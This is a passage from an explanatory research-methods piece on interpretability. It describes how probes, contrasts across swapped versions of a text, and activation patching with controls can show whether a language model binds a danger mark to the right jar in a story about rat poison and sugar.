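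The doctor comes first in two of the sentences, and two are in the passive, so neither the doctor's position nor the passive voice alone predicts the answer. Adding the first two values, subtracting the other two and halving the result gives 10.25, which reflects the doctor's role and not the word order. This example uses the model's answers, but the same calculation works for a probe's readings.

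The contrast can mislead if the effects multiply instead of adding. Suppose a model reacts twice as strongly to poison that comes early in the text, and twice as strongly to questions about the first jar. The four readings might be 4 for h_AA, 2 for h_AB, 2 for h_BA and 1 for h_BB. The contrast is then 0.5, although the model has no harm mark. A researcher can catch this by checking each version of the text separately. When the poison is in B, the reading is 2 for the question about A and 1 for the question about B, so the safe jar looks more dangerous. In the first set of invented readings, the poisonous jar has the higher reading in both versions.

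A third version, with flour in one jar and sugar in the other, would show how much of the signal is context-wide. If its readings average 0.1, then poison in the neighbouring jar adds 0.4 to the safe jar's reading, which averages 0.5 in the other versions. The model would then have both a harm mark and a weaker context-wide signal, and might still refuse to help with the sugar.

### Where to take the reading

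The contrast shows whether a signal is specific to one jar, but not when the model produced it. To find out when, a researcher would take the same reading at several places in the text. In the middle of the text, no question has been asked yet, so j is the jar that a mention refers to, such as "it" in "She moved it to the top shelf."

| | At the words "rat poison" | At a later "it" | At the last token of the question |
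|---|---|---|---|
| Stored mark | danger, with the jar's label | contrast near zero | positive contrast |
| Copied mark | danger, with the jar's label | positive contrast | positive contrast |
| Late lookup | the substance, with the jar's label | contrast near zero | positive contrast, probably in later layers |
| Context-wide signal | danger, without a useful label | high readings, contrast near zero | high readings, contrast near zero |

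If the last column shows a positive contrast, the signal isn't purely context-wide. The researcher can then use the middle column to identify a copied mark, if the reading is taken before any question appears. Reading several layers at each place helps catch a mark that is present in only a few of them.

It is hard to tell just by reading activations whether a model has marked an entity as dangerous or only looks up the danger later, when it needs it. Models automatically add associations like toxicity to a name, so a probe would probably detect danger at "rat poison" in both cases.

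With one poisonous jar among twelve, a probe that labels every jar safe is right 92 per cent of the time. Tang and colleagues had a similar problem with their boxes, where probes that always predicted "not present" could inflate the accuracy. Scoring the poisonous and harmless jars separately avoids this problem.

### What patching would add

To test whether a model stores danger information at the words "rat poison" or works out the danger later, a researcher could remove the danger direction at those words and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The researcher would then ask the model what the first jar contains and whether the contents can go in a cake. If the model still answers "rat poison" but no longer warns about the cake, it was using danger information stored at those words. A continued warning would be weaker evidence, because the model may have either worked out the danger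 later or used other copies of the information. Goel and colleagues suspected that harm information is spread over several features and layers.

To test whether the model uses a copied mark, the researcher would replace the activation at the later "it" with the one from the version where the other jar holds the poison. If the advice changes, the model uses the copy. If the advice stays the same despite a large contrast between the two versions at "it", the copy is there but the model may not rely on it.

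Each intervention needs a control of the same strength. Applying a random direction tests whether any disturbance of that size would change the answer. Applying the danger direction to a third, unrelated object, such as a kettle, tests whether the model has just become more or less cautious in general. The chef served the same purpose for roles. It also helps to predict a specific new answer, not just a worse one. When Dai and colleagues shifted an activation from one relation to the next in their grid, the original answer's score fell and the predicted answer's score rose. Moving the mark from the blue jar to the green one should likewise make the model warn against the sugar and approve the poison. If the model becomes incoherent or warns against everything, the patch has only shown that it is easy to disrupt.

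### Varying the distance and the reference

A good test would separately vary the distance from the words about the poison to the last mention of the jar, and the distance from that mention to the question. With a stored mark or a late lookup, the model has to attend back to the opening lines, so the total distance from the poison to the question should matter most. With a copied mark, a harmless sentence such as "she dusted the blue jar" just before the question could provide a fresh copy and restore a weak warning. The sentence might also help only by making the jar easier to identify, so the researcher would have to patch the activation there to find out which explanation is right.

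The filler should be identical in all four versions so that they don't differ in topic or length. The researcher should also train a new probe at each distance, because the direction for danger may change over a long text. A context-wide signal may also weaken with distance, but its contrast should be near zero at every distance.

Each kind of reference excludes a different shortcut:

- "The blue jar" repeats the name, so the model can find the jar by matching words. It shows how well the model does when the reference is easy.
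- "The first jar" excludes matching the name but allows the model to rely on order. The researcher should therefore also introduce the green jar first in half the texts.
- "The jar on the top shelf" excludes relying on order alone, if the shelf is equally often the first jar's and the second's.
- "It" excludes both names and descriptions, but the model may choose the most recent jar, so the last jar mentioned should be the poisonous one only half the time.
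- "The jar of rat poison" names the danger. If the probe doesn't respond even here, a low reading elsewhere means little.

The kind of danger should vary too. Suppose both jars hold sugar and the shop has recalled one of them. Swapping which jar the shop recalled changes neither the words nor the jars' contents, so a positive contrast at "the first jar" would have to come from the model binding the recall to the right jar.
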